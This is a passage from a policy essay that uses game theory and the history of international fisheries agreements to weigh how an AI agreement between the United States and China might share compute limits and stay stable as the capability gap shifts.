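The nine could threaten to abandon the agreement altogether, which would be a much harsher punishment, but Barrett argues that this threat isn't credible. Once a country had left, the others would do better to renegotiate and carry on, and a country thinking of leaving would know this.

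A simpler game in Barrett (1998), *A Theory of International Cooperation*, shows when a threat to stop cooperating if another country does is credible. Suppose that cooperating costs a country 4 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 3. If five countries all cooperate, each gets 5 × 3 − 4 = 11. If only three cooperate and one of them stops, the other two continue because they still get 2 each, more than the 0 they would get if both gave up. The country that stopped then gets 6 instead of 5. If only two cooperate and one stops, the other would get −1 by continuing, so it stops too, and both get 0 instead of 2. The threat is therefore credible in a group of two, which is the largest group that holds.

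In this version of the game, where every country gains equally from each act of cooperation, full cooperation can last only if the number of countries is no more than 1 + c/b, where c is the cost of cooperating and b is the benefit that one country's cooperation gives to each country. With a cost of 149 and a benefit of 1, the limit is 150 countries, and each would gain only 1 from full cooperation. Large groups are stable in the model when there is little to gain from them, and Barrett concludes that cooperation is weakest where countries need it most.

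Nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. He argues that the extra gain from acting together was small, because a ban was worth so much more than it cost that industrial countries would have wanted one even if nobody else acted. Negotiators still had to attract poorer countries and stop production from moving to countries outside the treaty.

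Later theory has weakened this result but not overturned it. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews three decades of work in which stable agreements typically have two to four members unless countries have an extra incentive to join. It finds that charging countries for leaving can make a larger group stable. Stability also depends on what a country expects the others to do after it leaves. If it expects them to continue unchanged, it will be tempted to leave, and if it expects the agreement to collapse, it will probably stay. The most plausible expectation is somewhere in between.

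Differences between countries can also help cooperation. *Model of an International Environmental Agreement Among Asymmetric Nations* (Singer and Musacchio, 2010) simulated an agreement to remove old satellites from orbit among 12 launching nations with unequal costs and benefits. The best stable group had six members, the three that launched most and the three that launched least. It removed 46 per cent as many satellites as full cooperation would have. Members that did less than their share of the work paid those that did more, and the payments were just large enough to stop anyone leaving.

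Barrett (1999) is more sceptical about side payments. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, he argues that on their own they have almost no effect on how much cooperation an agreement can sustain if it depends on credible punishment. The disagreement comes partly from different assumptions. Payments between identical countries only shift the incentive to defect from one to another, but payments between unequal countries can bring in one that can do the work at low cost and gains little from it. The United States and China differ in chips, energy and models, so the unequal case is closer to AI.

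For an AI agreement, the theory supports starting with the few states that can build the most advanced AI systems. In Barrett's model, two countries, unlike larger groups, can always sustain full cooperation if they expect to deal with each other for long enough. The model also assumes that nobody can be shut out of the benefits. This is true of a lower risk of a worldwide accident, which protects members and non-members alike, but members can withhold chips or access to AI systems from a country that leaves. An agreement that offered these benefits as well as safety would give its members a stronger reason to stay than one that offered safety alone.

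### Filling in the numbers for AI

In an AI agreement, A is the leading country and B is a follower. The 60 and 40 are what each gets under the limits, with income, security and reduced danger combined. Each country's outside option is what it would get from the same three sources in an unrestricted race. A's payment could be money, chips or access to its models.

Income is the easiest entry to estimate. Governments can see chip sales and company revenues, and can roughly forecast what a cap would cost. If the payment consists of chips, it has a market price. The outside options are much harder to estimate, because they depend on how well a secret rival programme is going, what a lead of several months would be worth to an army or an intelligence service, and how likely a race is to end in disaster. Reduced danger counts on both sides of the comparison, so a mistake in estimating it can reverse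 the answer.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a companion to Aarne and Petrie's paper on chips that could verify a country's promises, shows how much depends on such guesses. In its simple model, an agreement would be stable if a state that broke it had at most a 75 per cent chance of winning the race that followed, if the participants believed that developing AI without coordination carried at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and if they valued winning at no more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power.

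In a rough calculation that combines the thresholds, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to a state, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If the state has a 75% chance of winning, winning is worth 1.5, and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, breaking the agreement is worth 0.75 × 1.5 × 0.9, or about 1.01, which is almost the same as keeping it. If winning were worth 2, the chance of catastrophe would have to be at least one in three to keep the state in.

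Published assumptions about the chance of catastrophe fall on both sides of one in three. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI between two leading powers, and uses a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe from unrestrained development as the upper end of a range and 25 per cent as a lower case. In the rough calculation above, with winning worth twice the balance of power, a state that believed the 25 per cent figure would break the agreement (1.13 against 1), and one that believed the 75 per cent figure would keep it (0.38 against 1). Governments that differed only on this estimate could therefore disagree about whether to sign.

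Gan also includes the cost of monitoring, which the A and B example leaves out. Members have to watch each other closely enough to deter a secret restart, and the pause can last only while this costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Because compute keeps growing during the pause, a cheat could reach the frontier faster the longer the pause lasts. A follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader at the start of the pause, but less than six by month 24. Monitoring therefore has to intensify even though the capability gap stays the same. In Gan's main example, voluntary cooperation can last 18.9 months. It can last 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much, but is impossible from the start if monitoring costs twice as much.

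These durations depend on assumed national payoffs and should not be taken as forecasts. The more useful finding is that an agreement can pass the test at signing and fail it later without either country catching up. The salmon treaty failed because the benefits shifted between countries, whereas Gan's pause fails because the cost of staying safe during it rises.

Nobody can estimate the outside options precisely, but negotiators can work out how large they would have to be to break the agreement. If A's outside option in the example is 30, the agreement can survive until B's exceeds 70, provided that A is willing to pay B enough. Officials may find it easier to judge whether 70 is plausible than whether the true figure is 45 or 50.

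They can also compare drafts without knowing the exact values. Aarne and Petrie suggest asking which version of an agreement would least increase a country's chance of winning if it were the first to break it. An agreement that relied only on inspections might do worse on this measure than one that built limits into the chips, because a government could expel the inspectors and restart its data centres at once.

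## Estimating how the gains may move, and how countries react in advance

The worked examples assumed a shift in benefits. Someone designing an agreement also needs to know how large a shift to expect, how soon it may come, and what members will do before then. Fisheries researchers use climate projections to estimate the shifts and game theory to study how countries act in anticipation.

### Projecting where the fish will go

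*Timing and magnitude of climate-driven range shifts in transboundary fish stocks* (Palacios-Abrantes, Frölicher and colleagues, 2022) covered 633 commercial species. The team counted a species as a separate stock for each pair of neighbouring EEZs that share it, which gave 9,132 stocks. Their population model estimates how much of a species each patch of ocean can support, given its temperature, oxygen, salinity and depth, and simulates larvae drifting and adults migrating between patches. The ocean conditions came from a climate simulation of 1951 to 2100 that assumes high greenhouse gas emissions. The team ran the simulation ten times from almost identical starting points, so the differences between runs showed how much the fish would move through natural variation alone.

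The study tracked the centre of each stock's densest area and compared its distance from the middle of each country's zone. A stock counted as shifted once the ten-year average of this comparison moved outside its range of natural variation between 1951 and 2005. By this test, 23 per cent of the stocks will have shifted by 2030 and 45 per cent by 2100. The average date of a shift is 2036, with a spread of 28 years on either side.

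By 2030, only about 16 per cent of the shared stocks in an average exclusive economic zone will be divided between neighbours in a historically unusual way. For those stocks, a country's share of the catch will rise or fall by 59 per cent on average. Most agreements would therefore face little pressure by then, but a few would face a great deal.

The dates are less firm than the percentages. When Palacios-Abrantes and colleagues estimated natural variation in a different way, the average date moved from 2036 to 2057 and the number of shifting stocks rose from 4,119 to 5,258. All these figures rest on one climate model and one emissions scenario, and for the years up to about 2035 the choice of model often affects projections more than the level of emissions does. The projection also puts northern Europe among the regions where stocks shift late, yet the mackerel dispute began there around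 2007. Governments can learn from an average over thousands of stocks that many treaties will need to adapt, but not how many years the parties to any one treaty have.

Palacios-Abrantes, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Climate change drives shifts in straddling fish stocks in the world's ocean*, studied 347 stocks that live partly in EEZs and partly on the high seas. They used three climate models, with low and high emissions, to estimate the proportion of each stock on either side of the boundary, which is closer to what a treaty divides. The models project that this proportion will change significantly by 2030 for 37 per cent of the stocks with low emissions and 38 per cent with high emissions, and by 2050 for 54 and 62 per cent. Climate policy will therefore make little difference to the shifts that treaties face in the next few years.

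Researchers can predict how many stocks will shift better than they can predict the direction, and the direction determines who gains. In projections for low emissions, an average of 74 stocks move towards the high seas by 2030 and 49 move into EEZs, but the EEZ figure ranges from 27 to 71 across the three climate models. The results also depend on a single model of how fish respond to the climate.

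A forecast can go wrong if nobody has a full view of the present. Canada's Atlantic halibut fishery has a sustainability certificate, while the United States classes the same population as overfished, because each country assessed the fish in its own waters. *Shifts and expansion in a spatially structured fish stock spanning international borders* (Shackell, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) combined six sets of survey data from the two countries for 1990 to 2023. Halibut had increased on both sides of the border. After 2006 the centre of the population in Canadian waters moved east by about 12 kilometres a year, but over the whole period Canada's share of the fish stayed between 89 and 96 per cent. The surveys catch mostly young halibut and may miss some movement of adults, but they suggest that fish can move a long way without greatly changing how they are divided between two countries. Neither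 country could have seen this from its own data.

### How far Chinese models trail American ones

AI has no equivalent of sea temperature, a slow physical cause that researchers can simulate decades ahead. Negotiators have to rely on recent measurements, and recent measurements of the AI gap between the United States and China conflict.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines many tests into one index. On that index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, the figure Finke assumes, and the gap has varied between four and 14 months. Several other estimates from 2026 give the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports Stanford University's April estimate of 2.7 per cent. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*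 (2026), analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 per cent and also called this a record low. These figures do not form one series, because 6 per cent in June cannot be a record low on a scale that showed 2.7 per cent in April.

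The gap between models can also look small in percentages but large in months. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 came out in December 2025 and scored 144.6 on Epoch AI's index, 6 per cent below the 154.0 scored by Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released two weeks earlier. That suggests near parity. But OpenAI's o3, on sale since April, had scored 146.8, so the Chinese model was more than seven months behind. The margin of error for DeepSeek-V3.2 runs from 141 to 147. The lower end matches a smaller OpenAI model from January 2025, which would make the lag ten months. Any treaty clause that depended on "the gap" would have to specify the tests, the models and the unit.

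Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models also depend on who makes them. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, a test by a centre within the US government's standards agency placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro level with GPT-5, an American model eight months older, and showed the gap widening. An index by the independent firm Artificial Analysis shows the gap holding roughly constant, and The Decoder suggests that the government centre has a political agenda. Developers also have reasons to choose flattering tests. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 tests. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, counted 12 on which K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

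Most of the estimates in months fall between four and nine, so a designer could reasonably plan for a gap in that range. The trend is much less clear. In late November, seven weeks after the Chinese newspaper's record low, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could grow to nine months. He cited export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

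Forecasts differ just as much. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* predicts that a Chinese lab will top a major public ranking. Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* argues that closing the loopholes in American chip controls would give the United States a lead of several years. Both could happen, since a lab can top one ranking for a few weeks while its country falls behind overall. The larger uncertainty is what governments will do, because any forecast of which country will lead in AI depends on a guess about next year's export rules.

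### Chips, open models and cheaper training

Test scores reveal a shift only after it has happened, but compute can reveal it earlier because a developer has to obtain and install chips, then train a model on them, before there is anything to test.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI spent even more. These are company budgets, so an estimate of China's national share would also have to count large firms such as Alibaba and any compute the state holds. Still, the comparison suggests that compute is a loose guide to capability, since a tenfold advantage in spending has coincided with a capability lead of months.

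In written testimony to a congressional committee in 2026, Chan attributed the Chinese lag partly to export controls and partly to a shortage of capital. Anthropic attributes it to compute, though as a competitor of the Chinese labs it has an interest in tight export controls. But some evidence from China supports Anthropic's explanation. In July 2026 Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it was short of compute, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*, a summary of a newspaper report.

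Chip exports are easier to observe than national stocks of compute, but they are an incomplete record. Egypt Independent reported that the United States had approved sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip two generations behind the company's Rubin design. China had not yet officially allowed the imports, and Chinese chipmakers could not produce enough of their own. An export licence therefore shows what a country may buy, not necessarily what it installs. Anthropic also says Chinese labs have exploited loopholes in the controls, and official trade figures would probably miss some of the compute obtained that way.

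A country's chip acquisitions still give useful warning of a jump in its capability. Finke imagines that a country outside an agreement, once far behind, acquires enough chips to train at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre for them. On the construction times he uses, the members would have four to 12 months before it was ready. If they noticed only when the new model appeared, they would have no warning.

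Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, change the position of many countries at once. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. A country with no leading developer could therefore have a model close to the frontier within months, provided it had the chips to run it. This improves the country's outside option and makes access to closed models a weaker side payment. The short lag depends on companies continuing to release their models openly. China has organised its industry around open development and rapid deployment, according to *Two Loops* (2026), written for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. If Beijing changed that policy, the lag could lengthen quickly.

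The fall in the compute needed to train a capable model is the slowest of these changes and probably the easiest to extrapolate. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-4, which scored 126 on Epoch's index in March 2023. DeepSeek used about 3.4 × 10²⁴ for V3, a sixth as many, and the version released in March 2025 scored 137. If that continued, a compute cap that excluded most countries when they signed would exclude far fewer after a few years. But some of the saving may come from distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of copying American models this way on a large scale, and a country without access to stronger models could not count on the same saving.

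| Indicator | Notice it gives of a shift | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap on public tests | None, because the shift has already happened | The result depends on the tests and the unit, and secret models are missing |
| Compute spending | Some months | Company budgets are not national totals |
| Chip deliveries and data-centre construction | About 4 to 12 months | Smuggled chips and hidden sites may go uncounted |
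| Lag of open-weight models | None on the day of release | Companies can stop publishing |
| Compute needed to reach a given score | A year or more | Training figures are estimates, and copying lowers them |

Members would do best to watch chips and construction for early warning, then use the test scores to check whether they had interpreted those indicators correctly.

### Why a country overfishes a stock it expects to lose

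Warnings can also do harm. A government that learns its fish are about to leave may decide to catch them first. The economists Diekert and Nieminen published a model of this in 2017, in which a stock moves from country A to country B. The model uses new numbers and is separate from the earlier examples that used the same letters.

All the fish start in A's waters and move to B's in T equal steps. Each year the stock stays where it is with probability q, so neither country knows when the next step will come. The fish that neither country catches breed and produce next year's stock.

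The value of leaving fish in the sea also depends on α, which measures how strongly next year's stock responds to the number of fish left, and β, the weight a country gives to next year's benefits compared with this year's. If two countries act as one, their best combined catch each year is a fraction 1 − αβ of the stock. The model also assumes that doubling a catch is worth the same to a country whether the catch is large or small.

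Suppose αβ = 0.57, q = 0.5 and T = 2. A has all the fish, then half, then none, and the first two stages last two years each on average.

| Situation | A's catch (% of the stock) | B's catch (% of the stock) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries act as one | Shared | Shared | 43 |
| Rivals with no shift in prospect | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| First stage, A has all the fish | 51 | 0 | 51 |
| Halfway stage | 50 | 21.5 | 71.5 |
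| Last stage, B has all the fish | 0 | 43 | 43 |

A country's catch depends on the weight, k, that it puts on the size of the stock. For a permanent owner, k = 1 / (1 − αβ) = 2.33, and the best catch is 1/k, or 43 per cent of the stock. At the halfway stage A may lose everything next year, so its weight falls to 1 / (1 − αβq) = 1.40. It would like to catch 71.5 per cent of what B leaves, but it can reach only half the stock, so it catches all of that half. B catches 43 per cent of the other half.

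In the first stage, A has to allow for both its present position and the halfway stage:

k = (1 + αβ(1 − q) × 1.40) / (1 − αβq) = 1.96

A catches 1/1.96, or 51 per cent, of the stock. It has no rival at this point, and overfishes only because it expects to lose the fish.

At the halfway stage the two countries leave 28.5 per cent of the stock to breed. If they cooperated they would leave 57 per cent. A now takes 50 per cent of the stock and would accept less in return for this, but it has only an even chance of still having any fish next year, so it would not go below 38 per cent. B now takes 21.5 per cent and would accept as little as 8.6 per cent, because it will eventually own all the fish and so gains more from restraint. Together these minimum shares come to more than 46 per cent of the stock, but the best joint catch is 43 per cent. A needs at least 88 per cent of that catch and B would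 let it have at most 80 per cent, so no division satisfies both.

The same two countries could easily agree if they expected no shift. Each would need only about 44 per cent of the joint catch, so an equal split would work.

In the first stage, no division of the catch can help. A takes 51 per cent because that is best for A, and B has no fish to offer in return for restraint. B would have to offer something else, such as money. Diekert and Nieminen conclude that in some cases even two countries cannot reach an efficient bargain without side payments.

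It also doesn't help if both countries care more about the future, because that encourages restraint only in a country that expects to be there to benefit. If αβ were 0.8, the best joint catch would be only 20 per cent of the stock. A could still take 50 per cent at the halfway stage, so it would refuse to cooperate even if B offered it the whole joint catch.

### Fast and slow shifts, sudden and gradual shifts

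The speed of a shift here means how long it takes overall, which in the example is four years on average. If q is 0.9 instead of 0.5, the shift takes 20 years, and A's first-stage catch falls from 51 to 44 per cent, close to the best level. At the halfway stage the two countries take 63 per cent, compared with 71.5 per cent when the shift is fast. An agreement also becomes possible, because A needs 52 per cent of the joint catch and B would concede up to 63 per cent. Diekert and Nieminen find the same pattern in general, with more overfishing and less scope for cooperation when the expected transition is shorter.

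A shift can also be sudden, with the fish moving in a few large steps, or gradual, with many small ones. Sudden shifts generally lead to more overfishing. Suppose again that the whole transition takes four years on average. If the stock moves all at once, A catches 57 per cent a year until the move. With two steps A starts at 51 per cent, and with four steps at 48 per cent.

However, Diekert and Nieminen also find that countries are more likely to reach an agreement without side payments when the shift is sudden. One reason may be that cooperation can fail at the end of a slow transition. If the fish move in 20 equal steps, one each year without fail, then in the last year before they are gone A has 5 per cent of the stock and no future in the fishery. It would need 11.6 per cent of the joint catch to cooperate, but B would concede only 11.2 per cent. In the 20-year transition with two large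 steps, A always has a good chance of another year at the halfway stage, so the agreement can last until the fish leave.

Unlike the countries in the model, real governments have to guess the odds, and Diekert and Nieminen note that if one country becomes more pessimistic, overfishing may get worse. A forecast that the fish are leaving could have that effect even if it turned out to be wrong. The case for forecasting is still strong, because a slow shift leaves room for a deal that countries can use only if they see the shift coming. But it is safer to agree on the terms before publishing a forecast that one member will lose.

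### A leading country that expects to be caught

The AI counterpart of A is a country whose developers lead but expect to be overtaken. Because its lead is worth most while it lasts, the country may release models sooner, test them less, press its military advantage, or refuse limits that it would have accepted from a more secure position. These choices run down a shared resource, the margin of safety, which includes the time developers have to find out whether a system is dangerous before others copy or match it. A seven-month lead looks fragile, since even the fast shift in the example took four years.

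In some ways the comparison understates the temptation to race, because spending more on research may keep a lead in place, whereas overfishing does nothing to keep the fish in A's waters. A leader can also hold its rival back. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, American chip controls helped produce the seven-month lead. Such controls can slow the shift, and in the model a slower shift reduces overfishing. But the follower's response may cancel part of the effect. China has invested in its own chips and in open models that need less computing power, and a leader that expects the controls to fail has more reason to hurry.

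A rising country may also be less cooperative in AI than in the fishery. B is willing to let A have most of the catch because B will one day own all the fish and wants plenty left. A country catching up in AI has no such guarantee. It may expect a long contest with the old leader or with a newcomer, and so may race as hard as the leader does. This would leave less room for a bargain in an AI agreement than in the fishery.

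The comparison is weakest at the end of the shift, when A has nothing left. An overtaken AI leader would still have companies, chips and skilled people. It would also be exposed to accidents with other countries' models, so it would have reason to care about the safety margin it had helped to use up. In the fishery model, if the fish stopped moving halfway and A kept its half for good, A would catch only 43 per cent of the stock in the first stage, which is exactly the best level. The two countries could then agree on an equal split at the halfway stage. The 43 per cent figure depends on how much a doubled catch is assumed to be worth, but more generally, a country that keeps a lasting stake has something to conserve.

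The leader's choice therefore depends on whether it expects to become one of several powers or to be at a rival's mercy. If it fears that a stronger rival would dictate terms (the commitment problem), its position is close to A's in the model, and it has little reason to hold back. An agreement could reduce this pressure by guaranteeing every major member a minimum share of the limits and benefits, however the capability gap changes. The guarantee would have to be hard for the rising country to cancel later.

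Leaders will also act on what they believe about the gap, and in the autumn of 2026 they could choose between an estimate at a record low of 3 per cent and a warning of up to nine months. A government that wanted to race could find a figure to justify doing so. The members of an AI agreement could make this harder by pooling their data and producing one estimate, as the halibut researchers did. They would need to fix the method when they signed, before anyone knew which country the results would favour.

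## Choosing a rule for sharing limits and benefits

An agreed estimate of the capability gap affects members' shares only if the sharing rule uses it. Norway and Russia divide Barents Sea cod by fixed percentages, wherever the fish are. Canada and the United States use a formula to recalculate their Georges Bank shares every year. A group of Pacific island states allots each member fishing days, which members can trade. All three arrangements have lasted while the fish moved, and a similar version of each could be used for compute.

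### Fixed shares: Barents Sea cod

Northeast Arctic cod grow up in Russian waters and spawn in Norwegian waters. *The Teetering State of Norwegian-Russian Management Cooperation of Northeast Arctic Cod Stocks* (Brown, 2026) values the fishery at nearly $3 billion a year. Since the 1970s the stock has spread east into Russian waters, and the catch limit has fallen from a million tonnes in 2013 to 285,000 tonnes in 2026. Norway and Russia have never changed their equal split of the catch, mainly because they adjust other things instead.

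The most important of these is access to each other's waters, which a 1976 agreement secures (Stokke, *Management of Shared Fish Stocks in the Barents Sea*). The Norwegian government's *Kvanta i 2026 for gjensidig fangst av torsk, hyse, blåkveite og uer*, an annex to the 2026 agreement, let each country catch up to 200,000 tonnes of cod in the other's zone. Neither had a cod quota that large, so either fleet could have caught its whole share in the other's zone. If the cod move east, Norwegian boats can follow them. In the mackerel dispute, by contrast, Iceland gained fish that it could catch without anyone's permission.

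The two countries also swap quotas every year. Another annex, the Norwegian government's *Oversikt over fordeling av kvoter mellom Norge, Russland og tredjeland i 2026*, gives the figures for 2026. The largest part of the cod limit was 250,000 tonnes. The parties set aside 38,346 tonnes for other countries and halved the rest, which gave each of them 105,827 tonnes. Russia then transferred 6,000 tonnes to Norway, which left Norway with 111,827 tonnes and Russia with 99,827. Russia also gave up 4,500 tonnes of haddock, and Norway gave Russia 2,000 tonnes of redfish.

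Swaps can change the real division while the official one stays the same, so a fixed rule's percentages alone could be misleading. Stokke and Hoel (1991) found that the real division had become increasingly uneven, mainly because the Soviet Union was transferring less and less cod and haddock to Norway.

### Why Russia has not asked for more cod

Russia did not demand a larger share of the cod when the stock moved east, though some Norwegian commentators had expected it to. Anne-Kristin Jørgensen, a former participant in the joint fisheries commission, explains why in a chapter of *Marine Resources, Climate Change and International Management Regimes* (Stokke, Østhagen and Raspotnik, 2022). Sea temperatures in the region rise and fall in cycles, so if Russia won a larger share because the fish were in its waters, Norway could use the same argument when the sea cooled and the fish went back.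 The director of a Murmansk research institute dismissed the idea that the shift could affect Russia's share, saying "each country has its quota, independently of where the fish is located".

Fear of losing the agreement also helps to keep both countries in it. Without it, Russia's fleet would lose access to the large cod in Norwegian waters, and Russian boats might fish out the young cod before the fish could cross the border to Norway. Both countries take a large part of the catch, so neither could leave and rely on the other to conserve the stock.

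Russia was much less attached to fixed shares for stocks where it had nothing to lose. Norway used to manage Greenland halibut, redfish and saithe alone, but from the early 2000s Russia argued that these stocks now lived partly in its waters. The Greenland halibut talks show how hard it is to turn the location of fish into a share. Over the period the scientists studied, Norway's zone had most of the fish by weight, but the Russian zone had the most by number because the fish there were smaller. Norway wanted to use weight, and Russia wanted an average of weight and number. They also disagreed on whether to count fish around Svalbard, where Russia disputes Norway's right to regulate fishing.

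The working group on sharing criteria never delivered its final report. In 2009 the heads of the two delegations apparently agreed in private on 51 per cent for Norway, 45 per cent for Russia and 4 per cent for other countries. In 2017 they divided redfish, with 72 per cent for Norway, 18 per cent for Russia and 10 per cent for others. So the Barents Sea regime did respond to the shifting fish, by dividing stocks that had no established shares. The chapter speculates that Norway may have conceded on these stocks in return for Russian silence about cod, but offers no direct evidence for this.

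The warm years were good for cod, which probably helped the Norwegian-Russian agreement, because a larger total catch makes any share easier to accept. Ekerhovd (2010) simulated the effect of a warmer sea and found that a more productive stock made the agreement more stable.

### The cod agreement since 2022

The invasion of Ukraine put much more strain on the arrangement than the movement of the fish had. *Det norsk-russiske fiskerisamarbeidet* (Jørgensen, 2026) describes how Norway froze its institutional cooperation with Russia in 2022 but kept the fisheries talks. It also closed all but three of its ports to Russian fishing boats. ICES suspended Russian scientists, so a Norwegian-Russian working group took over the yearly advice, still using ICES methods. Russia left ICES altogether in 2024. Even so, the two countries cut the cod limit by 20 per cent in each of the 2022 and 2023 talks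 and by 25 per cent in the 2024 talks. Only the 2024 decision departed from the scientists' advice, by six percentage points.

In July 2025 Norway joined EU sanctions against two Russian companies, Norebo and Murman Seafood, which together catch 40 to 50 per cent of Russia's Barents Sea cod. Their boats would lose their licences to fish in Norway's zone. The head of Russia's fisheries agency, Ilya Shestakov, threatened to close the Russian zone to Norwegian boats within a month. He later suggested that Russia might reconsider how the two countries divided the quotas.

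Russia did neither. In December 2025 the parties agreed on a limit of 285,000 tonnes for 2026, above their scientists' figure of 269,550 tonnes (SeafoodSource, *Norway, Russia agree on Barents Sea quotas for 2026 but tensions simmer*). They divided it on the same principles as before (Norwegian Ministry of Industry, Commerce and Fisheries, 2025, *Norwegian-Russian Fisheries Agreement for 2026*). In October 2026 the delegations met in Istanbul, their first meeting in person since 2019 (Bye, 2026, *Norway and Russia Have Reached a Fisheries Agreement for 2027*), and raised the limit for the first time in six years.

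However, the agreement has weakened somewhat. Russia has suspended its part in a joint group that compares data to detect overfishing, and Jørgensen considers gradual erosion a bigger danger than a sudden collapse. The swaps may also come under pressure. Sedova (2026) reported in *Россия и Норвегия определились с общим объемом квот на 2027 год* that the two sides will discuss in the first half of 2027 how to calculate them.

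The cod record is good evidence that adversaries can keep to fixed shares through a war and a fall of more than 70 per cent in the total being shared, but the conditions that allowed this would be hard to meet for AI. The closest equivalent to fishing in each other's waters would be a right to use each other's data centres, which rivals would hardly accept for military work. The mutual threat may have a rough parallel, since American companies design the leading chips and China refines most of the world's rare earths. But Norway and Russia both expect to have cod for as long as they look after it, whereas a leading AI country may expect its lead to disappear.

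### A formula: Georges Bank

Georges Bank is a shallow fishing ground off New England and Nova Scotia. The International Court of Justice drew a boundary across it in 1984, but cod, haddock and yellowtail flounder cross it. After years of fishing these stocks separately, Canada and the United States agreed on a formula for sharing the catch in 2003 and first used it for 2004. The understanding is not a treaty, and neither country can enforce it in court.

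The formula combines each country's share of catches from 1967 to 1994 with the current location of the fish. Scientists estimate the location from Canadian and American trawl surveys and smooth the estimates so that one odd year does not move the shares much. In 2004 past catches counted for 40 per cent and location for 60 per cent. The weight on past catches then fell by five percentage points a year to 10 per cent in 2010 and stayed there.

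Haddock shows how this worked. The United States had taken 45 per cent of past catches, but its share for 2004 was 34 per cent, which implies that the surveys placed about 27 per cent of the fish on its side:

0.4 × 45 + 0.6 × 27 ≈ 34

With the 2010 weights, the same distribution of fish would have given the United States about 29 per cent. It therefore accepted a formula that was due to become less favourable, but had six years to adapt.

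| Stock | Total quota 2004 (tonnes) | US share 2004 | Total quota 2017 (tonnes) | US share 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cod | 1,300 | 23% | 730 | 20% |
| Haddock | 15,000 | 34% | 50,000 | 59% |
| Yellowtail flounder | 7,900 | 76% | 300 | 69% |

Several very large year classes of haddock then arrived, and surveys found more of the fish on the American side, changes the negotiators could not have planned for. The US share rose to 59 per cent, and Canada lost its majority without a new negotiation. Under fixed shares, the United States would have had good reason to demand one.

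The sharing formula did not rebuild the fish stocks. Cod stayed scarce and yellowtail flounder almost disappeared, probably because of earlier overfishing, poor survival of young fish and stock estimates that turned out too high. The formula also settled only how to divide the catch each year, not how large the total should be. For 2010 the two governments could not agree on a yellowtail limit because American law required faster rebuilding than Canada thought necessary, and Congress had to loosen the law for stocks under this arrangement.

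Two features of the design would suit an AI agreement. The period used to measure past catches ended nine years before the deal, so no country could improve its record by fishing more during the talks. The phase-in also meant that the country expecting to lose out had time to adjust.

The comparison is imperfect because governments cannot control where haddock live, but they do decide how much compute to build and how aggressively to develop their models. A sharing formula based on those decisions would reward the behaviour the agreement is meant to restrain.

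### A catch rule agreed in advance: Pacific halibut

Unlike the Georges Bank committee, the International Pacific Halibut Commission, which Canada and the United States founded in 1923, also has a rule for setting the total catch. Its scientists estimate how many breeding fish remain compared with the number there would be without fishing. Above 30 per cent, the fleets can fish at the standard rate. Below that, the rate falls in a straight line and reaches zero at 20 per cent. Everyone therefore knows in advance how a decline in the stock will affect the fishing rate. At 25 per cent, for example, boats would fish at half the standard rate.

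The commission had more trouble with shares. In January 2018 the commissioners failed to agree on catch limits, largely because Canada objected to the share that the survey method gave it. The previous year's limits stayed in force by default, and each government then made its own cuts. A year later they agreed on a formula for Canada's share in 2019 to 2022, which put a weight of 70 per cent on its recent historical share of 20 per cent and 30 per cent on the share that the survey-based method produced. For 2019 this came to 17.7 per cent, so the survey-based share must have been about 12.3 per cent:

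0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 12.3 ≈ 17.7

This weighting is nearly the reverse of the one for Georges Bank, and it protected Canada from most of the loss. Both sets of weights reflect how much change the losing side would accept, not a scientific result, and the two halibut countries limited theirs to four years. The halibut commissioners can also depart from their catch rule, so its main effect is to make departures visible.

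An AI agreement could copy the rule for the total more easily than the rule for shares. Members might agree, for example, that a test result showing a specified dangerous ability would lower the compute cap by a set amount. Like the halibut rule, this would need a measurement that members trust, but AI tests are much easier to manipulate than fish surveys.

### Tradable days: Pacific tuna

Eight Pacific island states, the Parties to the Nauru Agreement, control waters that supply a large part of the world's skipjack, the species in most canned tuna. They are Micronesia, Kiribati, the Marshall Islands, Nauru, Palau, Papua New Guinea, Solomon Islands and Tuvalu. Most of the boats that fish there belong to richer countries, which used to bargain with each island state separately and pay little for access. Since the end of 2007, the members have used the Vessel Day Scheme to limit the number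 of days that large net boats may fish in their waters each year. The territory of Tokelau also takes part in the scheme.

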